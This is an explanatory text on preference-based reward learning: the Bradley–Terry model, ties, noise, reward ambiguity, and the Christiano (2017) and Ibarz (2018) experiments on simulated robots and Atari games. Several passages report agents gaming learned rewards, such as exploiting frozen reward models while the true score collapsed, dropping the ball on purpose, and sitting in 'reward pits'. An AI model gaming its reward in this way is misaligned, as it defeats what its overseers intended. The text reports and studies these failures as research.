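Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become very rare as the gap between two clips grows. At a gap of 10, a person should choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people press the wrong key or look away far more often than that, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which changes the predicted probability to

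$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P+0.05$$

In the example, the adjustment lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.708. It matters much more when the two rewards are far apart. With a gap of 10, a wrong answer adds 10.0 to the loss under the plain model but only 3.0 under the adjusted one. Its effect on the rewards is also more than a thousand times weaker, because under the adjusted model the answer is most likely a slip.

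Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, $\mu_1=\mu_2=0.5$, and *RENEW* (2026), which uses comparisons to improve learned simulators, does the same. The loss is lowest when the two partial returns are equal. For the clips that scored 2.0 and 1.0, a tie gives a loss of 0.813, and minimizing it moves their scores closer together. A tie is evidence that the clips are equally good. The program discards pairs marked "can't compare" because that answer gives no evidence about the clips' relative value.

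Half a vote each is a workaround, because the Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two older extensions that do. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than some threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(1\succ2)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(2\succ1)=\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

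Here $d$ is the difference between the scores, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If equally good clips tie half the time, then $\alpha=\ln 3\approx1.1$. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, clip 1 then wins 48% of the time, clip 2 wins 11% of the time, and they tie 42% of the time. Rao and Kupper's formula violates Luce's rule that the ratio of the two win probabilities equals the ratio of the strengths, so Davidson (1970) chose a different formula that preserves it.

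Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if people perceive ties as in Rao and Kupper's model but have to pick a winner, assuming they then pick at random. In the example, clip 1 clearly wins 48% of comparisons and gets half of the ties, for a total of 68%. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those answers gives a difference of 0.77 instead of 1.0. A true difference of 5 shrinks only to about 4.5, so forced choices shrink small differences proportionally more than large ones, but don't change the order. Recording each tie as half a vote for each clip has the same effect on average, because it also splits ties evenly.

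It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Liu and colleagues found that a tie-aware model worked better for training language models, but other language models had supplied the tie labels, because datasets with human ties are scarce. Chen and colleagues trained language models directly on comparisons of translations and summaries. Adding nearly equal pairs to the data as if each had a clear winner made the results worse, but adding them as ties under either extension did not.

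### What the answers leave open

Even unlimited data may not determine a single reward function. In the simplest case, adding a constant to the reward of every step leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged if the segments being compared have equal length. If the constant is 0.1, two 25-step segments each gain 2.5, so the difference between their total rewards stays the same. Researchers usually compare segments of one fixed length, as in the standard offline set-up that *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes.

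If one clip has 30 steps and the other 20, the same constant adds 3.0 to one and 2.0 to the other. This changes the difference in total reward by 1.0, which turns an even choice into a 73% preference for the longer clip. Comparisons between clips of unequal length can therefore be used to estimate the constant, provided people actually count extra time as extra reward.

The constant is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long. But if an attempt ends when Hopper falls over, a large positive constant rewards the robot for merely staying upright, and a large negative one rewards it for falling over as soon as possible. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero, a convention that the comparisons don't support over any other.

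The scale of the learned reward depends on how noisy we assume people's choices are. A more general version of the model is $\hat P=\sigma(\beta\,(R_1-R_2))$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the partial returns and $\beta$ measures how consistent people are. Partial returns of 2 and 1 with $\beta=1$ give the same probability as 20 and 10 with $\beta=0.1$. Most researchers set $\beta$ to 1, which makes one unit of reward the gap at which people choose the better clip 73% of the time. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best unless the agent has to weigh the learned reward against something else, such as a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy.

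If the answers contain no contradictions, the scale of the rewards has no limit. Once a reward model predicts every answer correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers its loss further. Hamilton and colleagues show that when each item has its own score, the scores are finite only if, for every division of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Neural reward models rarely meet a condition like this, so researchers penalise large network weights.

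A less obvious ambiguity is *potential-based shaping*. A potential $\Phi$ is a number for each state, and shaping changes the reward of a step from $s$ to $s'$ into

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent receives a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays it back when it leaves. When the rewards of a segment of $n$ steps are added up with discounting, the potentials in the middle cancel and only the ends remain:

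$$G' = G+\gamma^{n}\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Over an infinite trajectory, the term for the final state goes to zero, so the return changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies and how much better each action is than the policy's average action in the same state. It does change the rewards of individual steps, the values of states and the partial returns of clips.

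For Hopper, let the potential be 0 when it is lying down and 2 when it is standing, and ignore discounting, which hardly matters over a second or two. In clip 1 the robot gets up from the floor, which earns no reward in the original function. In clip 2 it is already standing and shuffles forward, for a total of 1. The original reward function predicts that 73% of people will prefer clip 2. With shaping, clip 1 scores 2 and clip 2 still scores 1, so the prediction flips to 73% for clip 1. Yet both functions have the same optimal policy. (If people instead judge a clip by its regret, shaping makes no difference to their answers.)

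In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved which of these ambiguities remain when the data is unlimited and people answer exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, with known $\beta$. If people compare segments of every length and from every starting point, their answers determine the exact reward of every possible step, including the constant, because some comparisons are between a single step and an empty clip worth zero. If people only compare whole trajectories from the usual starting states, their answers leave open any shaping whose potential is the same in all those states, as well as the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach.

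Neither gap prevents an agent from finding the best policy in the same environment. But in a new environment, steps that were unreachable may become reachable, and the data contains nothing about their rewards. Skalse and colleagues did not analyze the case where segments have a minimum or maximum length, although researchers normally collect comparisons with such limits.

### Why noisy answers contain more information

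Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones, because how often people disagree with themselves or each other shows how strong a preference is. Take clips A, B and C with partial returns of 3, 1 and 0. A person who never makes a mistake prefers A to B and B to C, and would give the same answers if A were worth 1.5 or 100. A noisy person who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers A to B 88% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. If $p$ is the probability of preferring the first clip in a pair, the difference in partial return is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives 2 for A and B and 1 for B and C.

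An agent needs this information whenever its actions have uncertain results. Suppose one action always leads to B, and another leads to A or C with equal probability. If A is worth 3, the gamble averages 1.5, which is better than B. If A is worth 1.5, the gamble averages 0.75, which is worse. The perfect rater's answers are identical in both cases, so the agent can't work out from them which action is better.

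Noiseless comparisons can recover some of this if the clips combine several events. If one flip beats two hops and loses to three, a flip is worth between two and three hops. According to Skalse and colleagues, noiseless comparisons of segments determine everything except the scale of the reward in some environments, but little more than the order of the rewards in others. This affects the many experiments with synthetic labels, because in most of them the program that supplies the labels always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

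What noise reveals about the strength of a preference depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise. If people prefer A to B 88% of the time, the plain Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 2.0, but if one answer in ten is assumed to be random, the gap is about 2.5. Estimating the gap directly also requires many answers about each pair. With one answer per pair, the network has to pool answers about similar clips, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well it identifies which clips are similar.

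Harder questions can therefore be more useful than easy ones, because comparing options of similar quality measures the strength of a preference. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that recovering someone's preferences exactly requires seeing decisions arbitrarily close to the point where they would change their mind, which are probably the hardest to make. But close comparisons also produce more wrong answers. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with language models, comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, mainly because the differences in quality were larger and the labels more accurate.

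### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs to measure strength at all. Choosing the highest-reward response from several that a language model generates gives the same result under any reward function that ranks them correctly. On this view, predicting the exact probability of each comparison's outcome is harder than the task requires, and any training method that gets the order right is sufficient.

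Their alternative ignores the pairing and labels every response as a winner or a loser. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the response alone, and uses the classifier's log-odds of winning as the reward. The researchers compared this with the Bradley–Terry loss in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two main datasets. They labelled the responses with existing reward models and introduced errors so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. To test each learned reward, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses and measured the quality of that response. The classifiers generally did better, and their results declined less as label errors increased, but the Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

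That is good evidence for choosing among complete responses, but it doesn't carry over to a robot, which has to add up rewards over many steps. Suppose one trajectory earns 3 and then 0, and another earns 1 and then 1. The first has the higher total, 3 to 2. Taking the square root of every reward keeps the steps in the same order, but the totals become 1.73 and 2, so the second trajectory now has the higher total. A robot's reward model therefore has to get the spacing between rewards roughly right as well as their order.

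### Ranking more than two clips

Sometimes a person ranks several items at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all $K$ items, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $R_1,\dots,R_K$ are the scores in the order the person ranked them, then

$$P(1\succ2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{R_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{R_j}}$$

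With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For three clips with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability 0.665, and the second beats the third with probability 0.731. The probability of the correct ranking is therefore $0.665\times0.731=0.486$. Adding Gumbel noise to each score and sorting the clips gives the same formula. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies it to segments of simulated robot behaviour. Each segment's score is the sum of its predicted step rewards, and an AI model that interprets images judges the segments.

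A simpler approach splits each ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of four items becomes six comparisons. OpenAI did this for its 2022 language model InstructGPT. The six comparisons are not independent, however, since they all come from one ranking. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that splitting rankings and using the full Plackett–Luce formula both converge on the true reward function when it is a weighted sum of known features, but that the full formula uses large amounts of data more efficiently.

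In theory, longer rankings can also reduce the number of questions. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) proves that one ranking of $K$ items can replace up to $K/2$ separate comparisons of the same two trajectories. The proof puts several copies of each trajectory into the list and assumes that the person judges the copies independently. The researchers doubted that anyone would do so, and suggested that the saving might be an artefact of the Plackett–Luce model.

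## Deep reinforcement learning from comparisons in simulated robots and Atari games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced hand-chosen features with neural networks and tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari 2600 games. In the games, the only input to both the policy and the reward model was four consecutive greyscale screen images of 84 by 84 pixels.

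### Three processes side by side

The system runs three processes at the same time: one trains the policy, one sends pairs of clips to a person, and one updates the reward model. None of them waits for the others, so the agent keeps practising while the person thinks or takes a break. However, the reward function changes while the agent is learning from it, so an algorithm that reuses old experience would learn from out-of-date rewards. The researchers therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and mostly use fresh experience. The method they used for the robots limits how far each update can move the policy. This can leave the agent exploring too little when its reward changes, so they added a bonus for varied choices.

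Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. At these lengths, contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average.

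The contractors were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in the clips. They played each game for five minutes before labelling it. For Hopper, they were told to judge first by the robot's movement to the right, and to use its height to break ties.

### Three reward models instead of one

A neural network can easily memorise a few hundred comparisons without generalising from them. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and averaged their outputs. Each model learned from its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the comparisons with replacement, so some comparisons were repeated and others left out. The models tend to agree only where the comparisons determine the reward.

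The program also held back about 37% of the comparisons from each model to test it. If a model did much worse on these than on its training data, it was memorising the training data, and the program increased the penalty on large network weights. It aimed to keep the test loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

Before averaging, the program normalised each model's rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, because comparisons don't determine either. Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system as a side project, reports in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) that mistakes in normalising the rewards and the images made training fail for a couple of months, even though the reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout.

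### Which clips to show, and when

The program also used the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show a person. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, and each model predicted the probability that the person would prefer the first clip. The program then showed the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

Suppose the three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair of clips, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 both times. For the first pair, the predictions conflict, so either answer will be evidence against at least one model. For the second, all three models rate the clips as equally good, and if they are right, the person's choice will be random. The variance is 0.107 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the program asks about the first. Choosing pairs this way is a rough version of the volume removal that Sadigh and colleagues used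 for driving, with three networks in place of all the reward functions that fit the data.

The rate of questions fell during training. A quarter of the robot comparisons, and the first 500 for each game, showed an untrained policy. After $T$ time steps of robot training, the rate was proportional to

$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T+2\times10^6}$$

so it had halved after 2 million steps and fallen to a third after 4 million. The reward model has to be reasonably good at the start, or the agent may learn a bad policy that it never recovers from. But some labels have to remain for behaviour that appears only later. For the games, the reward model also trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, to give new behaviour enough weight.

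The exact labelling schedule may not matter much. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared falling, constant and rising labelling rates in *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for preference-based reinforcement learning, with the same total number of synthetic labels. They found no big gain from varying the rate in most environments.

### Removing hints about the task

In the usual version of Hopper, an attempt ends when the robot falls over. Even a reward model that gave every step the same positive reward would therefore teach the robot to stay upright, and the robot would appear to have learned from people's comparisons.

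The documentation for imitation, a software library for reward learning, warns that some common tests only require learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. For example, if an attempt ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, an agent given any constant negative reward will learn to get there. The documentation cites an experiment in which an imitation algorithm reached a third of expert performance without using any data from an expert.

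Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these endings. A robot that fell over stayed in the simulation, and the true reward included a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. In the games, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended. The researchers also blacked out the score and, in the racing game Enduro, the speedometer. For the robots, they dropped the usual penalty for large torques, because people can't see torques in a video.

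### Results on the robots

In some of the robot tasks, the agent had to move Hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a four-legged "ant" or a "half-cheetah" to the right. In the others, it had to reach for a target with an arm or balance one or two poles. People answered 700 questions for each task. For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels and others on the true reward.

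With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggested that this was because the reward model rewarded any behaviour that usually came before a high reward, which made the task easier to learn.

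On the ant task, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones, partly because the instructions told people to prefer an ant that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it worked less well.

The evidence for human labels is thinner than for synthetic ones, because each human result is a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of five. One of the researchers gave the feedback for the cheetah and the arm, and Hopper's progress was irregular because a contractor did not keep to the schedule. Repeated runs of these systems can differ a lot. When Rahtz reran a very simple task with settings that had worked before, only one run in three succeeded. A single run per task shows that human labels can train these robots, but it can't establish how much less efficient those labels are than synthetic ones.

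### Results on the games

The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic comparison labels, agents matched or came close to those trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert they learned more slowly but eventually came close. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but didn't reach the level of agents trained on the true score.

The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons per game, again for one run each. In most games, these labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. This may be because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others labelling the same run, or labelled in bursts that covered some stages of training much better than others.

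In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The agent that trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, than the paper was, writing that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout.

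In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human preferences beat the same algorithm trained on the true score. The player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent that acts at random rarely manages, so it learned little from either the true score or synthetic labels. People tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards overtaking, so they rewarded steps towards the goal, as they had with the ant.

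Hopper's backflip was one of three behaviours the researchers taught that had no existing reward function. The half-cheetah also learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave the feedback for all three themselves and judged the results by watching, which is weaker evidence than a score, but the method was designed for tasks without a reward function.

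### What each part contributed

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time and retrained it on synthetic labels. With single frames instead of clips, getting the same results on the robot tasks would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per comparison, though less useful per frame. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from people with conflicting preferences, similarly reports that with a fixed number of questions, the amount of behaviour in each question mattered much more than which clips the program chose.

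Another test trained the reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip, supplied by a program, instead of learning from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact score contains more information. The researchers attributed this to the size of the rewards, which varied a great deal and made the scores hard to predict. In the games, where they had avoided this problem by reducing each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

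Choosing questions by disagreement had mixed results, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wrote that it helped in around three quarters of the tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried it again on the Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, but dropped it because it was no better than random choice and slowed down training.

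Later tests on simulated robots were more favourable. Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by model disagreement worked better than choosing them at random on a four-legged robot, even though more of the selected pairs were ties. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), the method also beat random choice at every setting on recorded half-cheetah data. Its advantage was largest when the program started with 50 random questions. With 25, the models were probably too poor for their disagreement to be useful, and with 100 the reward model was already good.

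Choosing comparisons by the reward models' uncertainty has not worked for language models. Gleave and Irving tested several rules for choosing 4,096 comparisons of text summaries, and none was significantly better than random selection. The models' disagreement correlated only weakly with their actual errors (at most 0.36), probably because all the reward models started from the same pretrained language model and so made similar mistakes. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a different uncertainty rule on newer language models. The rule brought a negligible gain and took about 20 times as long per round, although it did stop one small model from losing its general abilities in some runs.

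Disagreement among three networks may be too crude a measure of uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that estimates a distribution over reward models. With only five samples from that distribution, it predicted preferences better than an ensemble of five networks. For now, choosing comparisons by disagreement is worth trying when the reward models train from scratch, but it often does no better than choosing them at random, which takes less computation.

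### Comparisons only at the start

The most important test used roughly the same number of labels but collected them all at the beginning of training. The resulting agents did badly and sometimes behaved very strangely. In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements.

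An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so early clips show many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model trained only on these clips can learn that missing the ball is bad but hardly anything about scoring. It may still predict the early comparisons very well. It fails only once the agent can return every ball, and by then nobody is labelling clips. Collecting more labels at the start would not help much, because the clips would show the same clumsy play.

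Leike and colleagues described the other half of the problem, which arises once feedback stops. The reward model then predicts rewards for situations that no person has judged, and some of its predictions are too high. Because the agent is trained to maximize predicted reward, training steers it toward those errors.

### Adding demonstrations

Starting with an agent that acts at random also limits what people can teach it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid enemies for some time before earning any points. A random agent makes no progress, so every clip shows failure and comparing clips provides little information. Even with good clips, people provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Ibarz and colleagues tried to solve both problems by starting with recordings of an expert game tester.

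Their procedure first trained a policy to imitate the recordings. This policy played the game, and a person or a program labelled 500 pairs of clips from its play. The reward model trained on those labels, and the policy trained on the recordings again, this time with predicted rewards. In each of the next 500 rounds, the agent practised for 100,000 steps, the annotator compared new clips, and the reward model was updated. In the runs with people, they labelled clips about every six hours.

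The agent learned Q-values, with an extra rule that the expert's action should have a higher value than any other action in the same state. It stored past experience without rewards, and the current reward model calculated the reward each time the agent reused an experience. This avoided the out-of-date rewards that had led Christiano and colleagues to use policy gradient methods.

Some runs also added 1,000 automatically labeled comparisons. The program paired each clip from the first 500 comparisons with a random clip from the expert and recorded the expert's clip as better.

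Ibarz and colleagues used six games from the 2017 experiments and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are difficult to explore. The largest runs used 6,800 labels, and others used a half, a quarter or a sixth of that. The table shows average scores for agents that had the demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic labels and the free labels. The last column shows average scores for agents that had the demonstrations and the true score.

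| Game | Expert | Agent with labels | Agent with true score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

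In these 2018 results, agents trained with preference labels beat the expert's average score in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, which would not be expected of an agent that only imitates the expert. In most games they did worse than agents trained on the true score, and the gap was very large in Seaquest.

The removal of episode endings partly explains the result on Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine that has to surface for air. Without an ending, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the agent could more than make up for it by spending the extra time shooting enemies, so it never learned to surface. The noiseless synthetic labels also didn't reflect how many more points the player earns for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

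About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, comparisons made the imitating agent much worse unless it also had the free labels. Agents without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement.

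But demonstrations can also hurt performance, as they did in Enduro, where the expert was relatively poor. In Breakout, good players open a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind them. The expert never did this, so labelling the expert's clips as better taught the agent to favour a weaker strategy.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours. Recording the demonstrations took about 12 to 84 minutes of play per game, so half an hour of demonstrations could replace several hours of comparisons.

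### When people try to help

Most of these runs used synthetic labels. Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to provide labels. With one run per condition, they found that human labels did better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. The two gave similar results in most games, but human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Random mistakes explain some of this. The contractors got between 5% and 10% of comparisons wrong, measured against the game score. When the researchers added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, performance hardly changed in most games but was much worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

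The other cause was that people tried to guide the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractor marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not punish death, and the agent became passive as a result. In Pong and Breakout, the contractor cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose to get an easy hit when play restarted. People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent collected the reward for looking promising and then repeated the same useless behaviour.

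Rewarding partial progress had helped in Enduro in 2017, because an agent that makes progress towards overtaking a car usually ends up overtaking it. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, an agent rewarded for walking towards a door may be able to earn that reward repeatedly without going through. Annotators who see clips of less than two seconds can't easily tell whether rewarding progress will lead the agent to the final goal.

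### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

By the end of a successful run, a reward model has learned from thousands of comparisons, so it should work very well for training a new agent. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the best run of each game and using it to train another agent from scratch.

In no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents whose reward model had kept learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found ways to earn predicted reward that had nothing to do with playing well. (Other researchers later measured this pattern, overoptimisation, systematically.)

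Over 1,000 steps, rewards from the frozen models trained on synthetic labels generally followed the true score well. Over 25 steps the match was looser, partly because a model could place a reward slightly too early or too late. If it rewards the moment before the character picks up a key, for example, an agent could get more reward by hovering next to the key than by taking it. In the original runs, such behavior would appear in new clips and lose comparisons, which would correct the model, but a frozen model is no longer updated.

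McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the experiment on the half-cheetah with synthetic labels. They varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of questions but kept the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the first agent better and the new agents worse. This is probably because a skilled first agent produces mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns to tell good running from slightly better running. A new agent starts by flailing, and the model has learned little about how to get from flailing to running.

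McKinney and colleagues also found a benefit of ensembles unrelated to choosing questions. In a small simulated world, an agent earned reward for staying inside one of two rooms. The first agent rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data about the other one. A single network sometimes greatly overestimated the reward in the other room, and many new agents trained on it went there and earned almost nothing. When new agents were trained on the average of five networks, they all did at least as well as the first agent. Ibarz and colleagues had used a single network, which may have made their frozen models easier to exploit. However, McKinney and colleagues warn that results from such simple settings may not carry over to larger ones.

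McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward model can train only the agent it was trained alongside, the procedure has learned a policy rather than a reward function. This is fine for someone who only wants a robot that does backflips, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to reuse the reward model with a better algorithm or a different robot.

Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong rallies that people should keep giving feedback while the agent trains, and Ibarz and colleagues concluded the same from the frozen models. In the 2018 experiments, agents exploited the reward model persistently only when it was frozen. With continuing feedback, the game score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when many labels were wrong. New comparisons then corrected the reward model, and the score recovered.

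## The cost of human labels and the ways to need fewer

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the person never makes a mistake. If one answer in ten is wrong, the limit falls to 0.53 bits. Each Atari agent in 2017 was trained on roughly five thousand comparisons, which hold at most 625 bytes, about as much as a hundred words of plain text.

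Christiano and colleagues estimated that the 5,000 labels for such a run took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. The computer that trained the agent cost about $25 for the day. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as human labor.

That conclusion depends on answers that take under four seconds and need no expertise. Anyone can see whether a car in Enduro is overtaking. A doctor comparing two cancer treatments might need five minutes, and at $100 an hour, 5,000 such answers would cost about $42,000. Paying more people wouldn't help a household robot learn how its owner wants the table cleared, because only the owner can answer, and few owners would sit through five hours of clips. Each new task also needs new labels, because a reward model for one task is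 normally no use for the next.

### Questions that people can answer

One way to need fewer labels is to choose better questions. Volume removal, the rule Sadigh and colleagues used for driving, selects the pair of trajectories on which the remaining reward functions are most evenly divided. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Asking Easy Questions* that the best question by this standard may be impossible to answer. Suppose a robot that picks up plates has to learn how fast to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference, so the answer will be close to random.

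They chose questions by *information gain* instead:

$$I(w;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q\mid w,Q)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $q$ is the answer and $w$ is the unknown weights in the person's reward function. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the person's answer would still be if the weights were known, averaged over the plausible weights. A good question is therefore easy for the person to answer, but its answer is hard for the program to predict.

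Suppose two equally plausible sets of weights remain. For one pair of trajectories, someone with the first set would choose A 95% of the time, and someone with the second set 5% of the time. The first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.29, so the gain is 0.71 bits. For another pair, the figures are 55% and 45%. The first term is still 1 bit, but the second is 0.993, so the gain is 0.007 bits. The first question is easier to answer and yields about a hundred times as much information, yet volume removal with exact choice probabilities scores the two equally.

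Bıyık's team tested both rules on four simulated tasks, with 100 random sets of true weights. Learning was faster with information gain on all four, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The team then tested the rules with 15 people on two of the simulators and 12 on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in both simulators they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

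This is good evidence against volume removal, but the user study did not include randomly chosen questions, which take the least effort to choose. The researchers also had participants rank the task's features first to make their answers more consistent, so users without this preparation might do worse.

The same formula gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. The program weighs the information it expects from each question against the burden of answering, such as the person's time, and stops when no question is worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal for a program that chooses questions by information gain. It is hard to decide how much burden a bit of information justifies. The researchers set this value using 100 simulated users whose true weights they knew, but a real person's true weights are unknown.

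### Waiting for the next question

Choosing a good question takes computing time, and the person has to wait for it. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) found that choosing each question by volume removal took 79 to 189 seconds on five simulated tasks. Choosing ten questions at a time reduced this to between four and six seconds per question.

The ten questions that score highest individually are often nearly identical. The method that worked best starts from the 200 highest-scoring questions, finds the two most similar, discards the less informative one, and repeats this until ten remain.

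Later questions in a batch cannot build on the answers to earlier ones. In an artificial test system, choosing questions one at a time needed the fewest answers. But if a person takes five seconds to answer a question about driving, then at the measured speeds, 30 questions chosen one at a time would take 42 minutes, long enough to answer 240 questions chosen in batches. This comparison somewhat favours the batch method, since it searched a set of trajectories that the researchers had generated in advance. Even so, a method that minimises the number of answers can easily take more of a person's time overall.

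Learning a reward function still took many answers, even though each function had only four features. Ten people answered 150 batch questions about driving and about tossing a ball. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum of features is easy to learn but can represent only a narrow range of reward functions. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which trajectories with similar features have similar rewards and each estimate has a measure of uncertainty. In one task, a robot played a version of mini-golf with eight targets. The Gaussian process needed only the speed and angle of the shot as features, whereas a weighted sum would need separate features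 for the targets, such as the distance to each one. The Gaussian process learned from less data than the methods it was compared with, but it is practical only with a small number of features, which somebody still has to choose.

Some researchers argue that neural networks have too many parameters for careful question selection to be worthwhile, and that they typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. The first claim has some support, because choosing questions by how much reward models disagree has had mixed results. The second is too strong, since 700 comparisons were enough for simulated robots in 2017.

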